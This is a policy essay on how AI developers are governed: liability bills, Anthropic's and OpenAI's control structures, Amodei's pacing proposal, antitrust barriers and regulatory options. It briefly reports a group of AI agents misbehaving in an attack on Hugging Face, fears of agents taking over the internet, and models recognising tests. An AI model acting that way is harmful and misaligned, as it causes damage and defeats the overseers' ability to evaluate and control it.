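- The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, and let people sue over them in the same way as over other faulty goods.
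- The AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable for hacking by AI agents if they knew or should have known about an agent's abilities and failed to take reasonable precautions. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says that the penalties could be criminal as well as civil.
- The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

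Other proposals would limit developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish technical information about those products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House draft would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build models. The House draft would leave in place general consumer protection law, which many of the states' cases against OpenAI appear to rely on.

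Any federal bill that does not pass by early January will have to start again in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto a bill.

### Whether liability would stop useful products

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, fears that liability would deter useful products and do little to prevent catastrophes. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that American innovation has often flourished where the law limited liability, as with COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. Software companies have long avoided most lawsuits by disclaiming responsibility in their contracts, and Ball thinks that broad liability could halt the growth of software.

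Weil answers that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the cost of liability, and development will continue at roughly the same pace. That holds when developers and customers get nearly all the benefits. But a medical model might earn its developer $3 billion a year, bring another $4 billion of benefits to people who do not pay for them, and cause $5 billion of expected harm. Society would gain $2 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $2 billion and withdraw the model.

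Ball's worry is therefore reasonable for products whose benefits spread widely, such as vaccines. A subsidy would be a better remedy than a cap on damages, because a subsidised developer would still pay for every accident. With damages capped at $100 billion, the precaution worth $5 billion to society would save the firm at most $100 million in damages.

Ball also believes that liability only weakly discourages companies from taking catastrophic risks, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. This is a good objection to waiting for a catastrophe and then suing, but a weaker one to punitive damages for near misses, which would turn a remote loss into bills that managers had to pay regularly.

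Ball suggests several compromises. One would protect developers from lawsuits if they followed industry standards. Developers would know how to avoid liability, but once they met the standards they would have no financial reason to do more, even if the standards were too weak. Another would let AI systems negotiate contracts that divided the risk between developers and their business customers. Such contracts would work better for harm to customers than for harm to third parties, who never agreed to them. Ball would allow the contracts to include compensation for third parties, but he doubts that they could deal with catastrophes, for which he suggests separate technical standards or a collective insurance scheme.

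## The view that the company itself must be built differently

Suleyman proposes companies with a social purpose as well as a profit motive, which would treat containment as part of their job. Liability makes accidents more expensive for a developer but leaves the same people in charge, answering to the same shareholders.

A modest change in a company's purpose could lead it to buy safeguards it would otherwise reject. In the first example, the developer rejected a $100 million safeguard because it would have saved the company only $50 million, although it would also have saved outsiders $450 million. If the directors had counted each dollar of harm to outsiders as a loss of just 12 cents to the company, the safeguard would have been worth $104 million to them and they would have bought it. It is hard to get directors to count such harm when doing so is expensive, and to protect them from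 dismissal when they do.

### What Suleyman tried at DeepMind and Inflection

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders secured a promise of an ethics and safety board. The companies never named its members. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure that would give DeepMind a public mission and outside trustees. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. Google owned DeepMind, so it could refuse any arrangement that limited its control. Google also set up an outside council on AI ethics in 2019, but dissolved it after about a week amid protests over its members.

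Suleyman had more freedom at Inflection, an AI company he co-founded in 2022 as a public benefit corporation. The company planned to train models up to 100 times larger than the leading models of the time. In the 2023 interview *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Rob Wiblin asked him whether Inflection was speeding up the race his book warned about. Suleyman replied that training runs of that size were not dangerous in themselves and that others would build such models anyway. He also said that taking part gave him influence, for example over the voluntary commitments seven companies had made at the White House. One listener objected that a chief executive who wanted to minimise the danger would first try to arrange a slowdown among the four or five companies in the race.

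In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection kept its legal form, but a charter binds a company and its directors, not employees who leave. Most of the people who had built Inflection's models now worked for an ordinary listed company.

### What each legal tool can force

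A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that directors may also consider the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. But Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, gives those people no right to sue. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue, and courts will generally accept any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it. The law therefore allows directors to delay a dangerous model but hardly ever forces them to.

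A company's purpose can be vague. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors could cite it to delay a model that might help terrorists, or to release the same model because it might help cure a disease. Companies can also rewrite their purposes. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, included the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

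Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit chooses the company's directors. The nonprofit's board has no duty to raise profits and usually picks its own successors, so investors cannot vote it out. State attorneys general can sue the nonprofit if it neglects its mission.

A cap on returns limits how much investors can earn and sends anything above the limit to a nonprofit or the public. OpenAI's first outside investors, for example, could earn up to 100 times what they put in. A cap makes investors more cautious only when they are close to reaching it. Suppose a risky release has an even chance of doubling or halving the value of an investor's stake, which the cap limits to $100 billion. If the stake is worth $20 billion, the gamble raises its expected value to $25 billion, so the investor wants the release. If the stake is already worth $100 billion, the investor can't gain anything, and the gamble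 lowers the stake's expected value to $75 billion. Even when a cap makes investors cautious, it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the release.

A trust that elects directors influences a company less directly than a nonprofit parent does. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, but those directors still owe duties to shareholders.

Founder shares with extra votes protect the founders' choices, whether they favor caution or speed. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, according to Weinberg. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter.

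| Tool | Who could stop a profitable but unsafe release | Who could remove that person |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | The chief executive or the board, if they choose to | The board can remove the chief executive, and shareholders can remove directors |
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board, by replacing the company's directors | Usually only the rest of the nonprofit's board, or a court |
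| Capped returns | Nobody gains this power | Does not apply |
| Trust that elects directors | The trust's directors, if they have a majority | The trustees |
| Founder shares with extra votes | The founders, through the directors they elect | Nobody, while the shares keep their extra votes |

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic combines three of these tools. It is a public benefit corporation, its founders have extra votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of its directors. According to its prospectus, the company divides power among five classes of stock.

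| Group | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, through a single share | They cannot dissolve the trust without other shareholders |
| The trust | Elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth | The fourth needs the approval of a board committee |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the votes on general matters | The founders' share can always outvote them |
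| Other employees | Special shares that vote on a few matters | No extra say in ordinary decisions |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost no votes | They can gain votes only by buying ordinary shares |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the founders' share. With all seven still there, any four can decide a general shareholder vote. Their control will end about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

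By itself, the trust can be sure of choosing only three of Anthropic's seven directors. NPR describes it as appointing four, which would be a majority. But according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust nominates the fourth director and can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require its members to be independent, but according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it.

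Suppose Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted to release a profitable model that the trustees thought unsafe. They could advise against it, but they have no power to block the release or dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could replace their three directors with people who opposed the release, but those three would need a fourth vote to order a delay or appoint a new chief executive. If the director in the shared seat sided with Amodei, the trustees could not replace that person without the nominating committee.

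If the trustees won a majority, the founders could try to dissolve the trust. All seven founders would have to agree, as would a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that the two groups together can overrule it.

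Employees would have a financial reason to join such an alliance, because a delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost them about $23 billion together. One safeguard is that any single founder can save the trust by refusing to dissolve it. Another is that, by Mowshowitz's account, the employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how much stock each has pledged to charity, so they may favour people who care more about the company's mission. But even an employee who has given stock away might want it to be worth as much as possible to the charity.

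The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens but does not remove their personal interest in the share price. A founder who kept 20% of a $20 billion stake would still lose $400 million if the price fell by 10%.

#### Whether the trust could use its power

The trustees hold no shares and receive none of the profits, as Anthropic said when it appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Weinberg, and often attend board meetings.

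Expertise may be a bigger problem than independence. Anthropic set out to recruit trustees with knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, noted before the listing that the trust had lost its two AI safety experts. Its remaining members knew more about foreign policy and economics than about losing control of AI. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026. Mowshowitz still thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who cannot judge a technical dispute for themselves will struggle to overrule the researchers who built the model.

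The trust also gained its powers slowly. Under an earlier charter, discussed in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, it would get a board majority by May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, so the board could influence the date by choosing when to make that determination. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. A director left in May, and by Kingston's count the board was then split three to three.

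Anthropic had commercial reasons to limit the trust's power. After OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic whether the same could happen there. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had chosen most of the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic about the design, said stability was a key aim, but she thought a similar crisis was still possible.

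Anthropic's structure thus protects the founders well from outside shareholders but gives the public much less protection from the founders. If all seven founders wanted to take a dangerous risk, the trustees would need help from a director they could not choose alone, and might then lose all their powers.

### OpenAI's foundation and its company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019, with the nonprofit's board in control. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares campaigned for his return. He returned five days after the firing, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left the board.

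The directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. If the board had kept control, it might have been left with hardly any staff. Microsoft showed that such an offer could be serious when it hired staff from Inflection four months later.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The foundation received about 26% of the company's shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but it kept the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Investors now hold ordinary shares, so their returns are no longer capped.

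Two conditions deal directly with unsafe releases. The foundation's safety committee can require OpenAI to halt a release, even if its executives think the model is ready. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. On paper, these conditions are much stronger than the powers of Anthropic's trust, which is guaranteed to choose only three directors and cannot block a release.

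The weakness in OpenAI's structure is that the foundation and the company have had largely the same directors. When the new structure took effect, everyone on the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. To block a release they had approved as directors of the company, they would have to reverse their own decision as directors of the foundation. The foundation's board can also change who sits on the safety committee. If the committee and the board disagreed, outside pressure would have to come mainly from the attorneys general, who can enforce the conditions but may not learn of a dispute before the release.

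### The argument that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

Some critics think such details hardly matter. Training frontier models costs so much that developers depend on large investors and on the technology companies that supply computing power. These backers have to justify enormous spending to their own shareholders, so they will prefer a developer that seems determined to make as much money as possible over one that might shelve a finished model for the public good. The critics conclude that a developer that puts safety ahead of profit will lose its funding, and a less scrupulous competitor will take its place.

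On this view, a developer's charter lasts only until it conflicts with profit. The company's leaders can then argue, as supporters of the race to the top do, that a safety mission depends on profit. Executives and investors can also change the company's structure, as OpenAI did. If neither works, researchers can move to another company and suppliers can provide their computing power to someone else.

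The critics conclude that people who worry about AI should spend less time on boards and trusts and more on laws and the companies' efforts to weaken them. An elaborate corporate structure may even do harm if it persuades voters and politicians that developers are already acting in the public interest.

Events at DeepMind, Inflection and OpenAI fit this argument well. Anthropic's listing fits it less well, because investors paid more than the planned price range for shares that can never outvote the founders. This does not settle the question, because some investors may have accepted the structure expecting that it would never cost them much. The sale does show that a developer can raise a great deal of money without giving new shareholders control.

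Anthropic also depends less on new investment than it once did. It had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and roughly broke even on its operations in the first half of the year. A company with that much money could afford to delay a model even if investors disapproved.

Anthropic's contracts leave it less room to slow down. Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*, puts the company's total spending commitments at about $901 billion, mostly for computing power. In October Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $81 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 11 years of revenue at that pace. The Los Angeles Times points out that the company must pay for much of this capacity whether it uses it or not. Anthropic will have to grow quickly to pay these bills, and giving the founders extra votes will not reduce what it owes. This supports a milder version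 of the critics' argument, that a developer can afford some delays but not a long period without growth.

### What structure can do at the margin

A charter can protect directors who already want to be careful. In an ordinary company, they can usually justify delaying a product by arguing that caution will benefit shareholders in the long run. They have much less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. He told La Nación that Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

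This could matter a great deal for a frontier developer. A buyer willing to take more risk by releasing models sooner might value the company more highly, and ordinary directors might then have to sell to the least careful bidder. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that the founders can also block an unwanted takeover with their votes, and that the company told investors its structure could discourage such offers. After the founders' special share expires, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile shareholder would normally need to win two annual elections to gain a majority.

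Legal protection also makes cautious decisions easier to defend. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, at a cost to shareholders. An investor who bought shares after reading this would have a weaker case for suing over a delay. But this protection makes little difference if the directors do not want to delay.

Showing that a structure has made a difference requires finding a decision that the executives or shareholders would not have made without it. Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model in 2026 is weak evidence. Gadinis told NPR that the delay was possible partly because the founders and the trust agreed, at a time when they felt Anthropic was ahead of its competitors. The founders might have made the same choice without the trust.

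This view would be more convincing if Anthropic's trust replaced a director over a safety dispute and the founders accepted the result, or if OpenAI's safety committee stopped a release that Altman had approved. Outsiders may now be more likely to learn of such events at Anthropic, because listed companies must disclose board changes and face more questions from investors. The hardest test for either company would be whether its directors would withhold a model that could win back customers it was losing to a competitor.

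## The view that rules must bind every developer

Directors who hold back a model can lose sales to competitors that keep selling theirs. A rule that binds every developer prevents much of that loss. In the first example, a $100 million safeguard also cost the developer $150 million in lost profit, so it paid for itself only if the developer bore at least half of the accident's cost. If competitors had to install the same safeguard, few customers would leave, and it would pay for itself if the developer bore only about 20% of the accident's cost.

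A company can gain from a rule that it would never follow alone. Suppose three developers each bear 10% of the harm from their own accidents, so each saves $50 million by adopting a safeguard. An accident at one company also turns the public against the others, so each developer saves another $30 million for every rival that adopts the safeguard. A developer that acts alone gives up $250 million to save $50 million. Under a common rule, each spends $100 million and saves $110 million, so all three would support the rule.

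Rules can also reduce developers' need to trust each other. When two developers were deciding whether to delay a release, each needed to be more than 80% sure that the other would delay too. If releasing early were certain to bring a fine of just over $20 million, delay would be the better choice whatever the other did. If regulators caught only one early release in ten, the fine would have to be more than $200 million.

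### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

The best-known advocate of the race to the top now wants rules of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of AI agents could misbehave. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

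Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models can, so an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators*: each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its safety promises.
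2. *Democratic coordination*: developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. *Global coordination*: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators could make the second step easier, since companies are more likely to hold back if their rivals can't secretly pull ahead. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what the second step might involve. Developers could agree, for example, that a model able to exploit software flaws by itself must pass certain safety tests before anyone develops it further. They could also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

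Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Without the threat of penalties, an evaluator can report a problem but can't make the company fix it. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei as writing that regulation would be the most effective way to slow development because it would cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Amodei wanted developers to set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time.

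#### How OpenAI and the US government replied

Sam Altman agreed on 12 September, the day the essay appeared, and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that the next day he welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for them. He also said "pacing" did not mean stopping. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that he expected development to be slower than it could be, because safeguards and monitoring are costly.

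President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that the United States must not give up its lead over China. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in July that officials in his administration privately considered a completely hands-off approach untenable. Fears of cyberattacks had already pushed them to improvise regulation twice that summer, over models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 29 September Trump presented a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, agreeing to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the agreement in court. The accord also names no common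 auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no fine, so the accord does little to change companies' incentives in a race.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. The last two measures would change a race the most, because they would limit how far a developer could get ahead by cutting corners.

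### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. They say this would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that the heads of the other companies publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published the essay. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

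American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement between AI developers to slow down as a limit on output, in which case a safety motive would probably not make it legal. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company still choosing its own pace, would carry much less legal risk.

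The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court ruled that competitors cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants stricter AI liability, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more receptive and offered to meet any frontier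 developer with a specific concern.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan.

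The government issued guidance of this kind in 2014, saying that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Developers could exchange warnings about dangerous model behaviour on similar terms. But the guidance did not cover agreements about when to release a product or how quickly to improve it, which are central to pacing. Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it, so customers could still sue the developers.

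A law would avoid most of these problems. Companies that each obey the same speed limit have not made an agreement with one another, and even the subscribers suing them accept that they may ask for such a law. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact, but also a reason for public rules.

### Mandatory testing and disclosure

The first American rules for frontier developers mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large AI companies report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that focused more on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

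Such a small penalty has almost no direct effect on a developer's choice. If a $100 million safeguard reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point, it saves the developer only $10,000 in expected penalties. Disclosure has to influence developers through other people. Customers can compare developers, employees can object to weak safeguards, and a victim's lawyers can show that a company knew about a danger.

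But disclosure can discourage developers from looking for problems, because those that look hardest have the most to report. Requiring every developer to run the same tests largely removes that disadvantage. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going beyond the laws in California and New York by requiring regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would set national rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A threshold like this spares small companies, but it can become outdated if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

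The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed allowing stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes him as adding that obeying the rules should not protect a developer from liability. If it did, developers would have little financial reason to exceed the minimum.

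### Private regulators that compete for clients

Governments may struggle to keep test methods up to date. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set the required results and leave the methods to private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is the law professor who discussed Anthropic's trust with the company, and Jack Clark is one of Anthropic's co-founders. Under their plan, a government would license the regulators and require every developer to hire one. The government would check the regulators' work and could withdraw a licence. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's targets.

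Licensed regulators might also compete by being lenient, as auditors can. The difference is that a developer could not refuse inspection, and a lenient regulator could lose its licence. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how the government pays or penalises the regulators, according to *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023). The paper uses a game-theory model in which companies and regulators gradually adopt whatever behaviour gives them the highest payoff.

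A regulator that is paid a bounty for each unsafe developer it catches has a reason to cut back on inspections once they make developers behave safely. Suppose the bounty is $20 million and a thorough inspection costs $3 million more than a superficial one. If developers know that inspections are thorough, they behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and loses the extra $3 million. If it switches to superficial inspections to save that money, developers can become careless again.

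Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose the payment is $10 million and a superficial inspector has a 40% chance of losing it. The inspector saves $3 million but loses $4 million on average, so a thorough inspection is more profitable even when every developer is safe. This works only if the government can discover enough of the regulators' mistakes. If the chance of losing the payment were 20%, the average loss would be only $2 million, and the superficial inspection would be more profitable again.

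### Taxes and subsidies on computing power

A government could also try to slow the race by taxing computing power. It can measure chips and electricity more easily than a model's safety. But developers use computing power for safety research as well as for making models more capable, so a tax could reduce both.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When the developers are alike, a higher price for computing power increases safety only if performance responds more strongly to spending than safety does.

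Suppose a tax makes every developer halve both kinds of spending, and a model's danger is proportional to its performance. These are two possible results:

| Effect of halving both kinds of spending | Performance | Protection | Protection relative to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance responds more | Falls by 40% | Falls by 20% | Rises by a third |
| Safety responds more | Falls by 20% | Falls by 40% | Falls by a quarter |

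In the second case, a subsidy would be better than a tax. The race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is also a reason for caution, because less computing power makes a race among many firms safer in the model but a race among a few firms more dangerous. A government that did not know which case it faced could make matters worse with either policy.

In theory, subsidising only safety research would avoid this problem by making safety cheaper without making performance cheaper, but the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a subsidy for reinforcement learning from human feedback would also have helped developers race.

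Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. But choosing the developer is difficult, because helping one that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually reduces the danger, while helping one only slightly more concerned often increases it. A government that gave money to whichever company had the best reputation for safety could therefore do harm.

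### A cautious public developer

Some people want a public laboratory to build frontier models instead. It would not need to please investors, so it could publish safety research for everyone to use and delay a model without losing its funding. Its caution might also influence its rivals. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down, the others slow down somewhat too.

But that result concerns a lab already in the race, and a new public lab would add a competitor. Private developers could keep racing each other unless the public lab was far ahead or the government restricted them. Getting that far ahead would be extremely expensive, given Anthropic's spending commitments alone.

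A public laboratory would also be only as cautious as the government that owned it. A government worried about China might push it to move faster. Governments are also legally protected from many lawsuits, as Weil points out, and that protection would apply to the laboratory's accidents. The proposal is more attractive for safety research, because a public laboratory could fund work that helps every developer without trying to win the race.

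### Whether large companies would use the rules against rivals

Many critics distrust the companies that ask for regulation. Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the pacing proposal self-serving because slowing development would help the leading companies just as competitors were catching up. The American Conservative predicts that regulation would create an AI cartel, since only large companies could afford to comply. A testing programme that cost $20 million a year would take about 0.02% of revenue at a company earning $81 billion, but 20% at one earning $100 million.

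Amodei answers that the effect depends on what the regulation contains (Fortune, 2026). A post archived by The Code gives Anthropic's case in more detail. SB 53 exempts smaller companies through a $500 million threshold, and Anthropic has supported stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. Under the version of pacing Anthropic prefers, only the best models would have to slow down, so challengers could catch up.

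This is a good but incomplete answer to the claim that all such rules protect the leaders. A challenger that caught up would face the same speed limit and could not easily overtake them. The leaders would also save money if nobody could outspend them on the next model. They may therefore benefit from pacing even if it helps challengers at first. That would not make the rule a bad one, since a company can profit from a rule whether or not the public gains too.

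The details deserve more suspicion than the general idea. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework for federal regulation gave far more detail on how national law would override state law than on how anyone would measure risks or choose assessors. Developers could quickly get the protection they wanted, while their duties would remain undefined until others worked them out. A safer bargain would delay any limits on state law until the federal tests were in force.

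### Whether regulators know enough

Regulators usually know less about a model than the company that built it, so they could require safeguards that don't work, or spend time on familiar dangers and miss new ones. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that most of what a system like OpenAI's would need to work does not yet exist. Schwarcz and Wolff think regulators face many of the same problems as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require.

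Their answer is to begin by collecting information. For two decades American regulators largely left private companies to gather data on cyberattacks, and Schwarcz and Wolff argue that much more would be known about which defences work if reporting had been required earlier. AI regulators could avoid that mistake by making developers report accidents and near misses now. Embedded evaluators could also tell regulators about models that a company uses only internally.

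Ignorance about how to make models safe is a stronger objection to detailed technical rules than to regulation in general. A regulator can require a developer to show that a model is safe enough without telling it how to make the model safe. The regulator still has to judge the evidence, which is hard when models may recognise that they are being tested. Until tests improve, a limit on how quickly developers increase their models' abilities may be easier to justify than a certificate that a particular model is safe.

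### Whether domestic rules would help foreign competitors

Trump mainly objects that restraint in the United States would help China. Domestic rules can apply to foreign models sold in the country, so foreign companies need not gain an advantage over local ones. But the rules can't cover a model that a foreign company trains and uses elsewhere, even though an accident with it could cause harm across borders.

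According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by preventing model theft. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If American developers lead by a year, a six-month delay for testing would still leave them ahead. But repeated delays could use up the lead unless the chip controls also slowed their Chinese competitors.

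The same controls could make a global agreement harder to reach. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Some cooperation continues, and Amodei has welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both countries respond to an accident, but it would not stop either from racing.

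## Do customers and investors reward safer AI?

There would be less need for new laws if careless AI developers already lost customers and investment. Amodei and others who think safety is profitable expect businesses to choose models they can trust, while those who think competition defeats safety expect businesses to choose whichever model is best or cheapest. Sales figures and share prices are one way to test these expectations.

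### What would count as evidence

Researchers could measure how much buyers value safety by running an experiment with people who choose AI models for businesses. They would show them pairs of imaginary products that differ in price, accuracy, speed and safety record, and ask which they would buy. If buyers split evenly between a model that costs $10 per million tokens and a safer but otherwise identical one that costs $11, the typical buyer values the extra safety at $1 per million tokens, or 10% of the cheaper model's price. The researchers would have to describe the safety feature precisely, because a buyer might pay 10% more for a model that never leaks the buyer's own files but nothing extra for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

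Purchases are better evidence of whether customers value safety than answers to hypothetical questions, because people can say they would choose a safer product without having to buy it. After an accident, researchers could check whether the developer lost more customers than rivals that had no accident.

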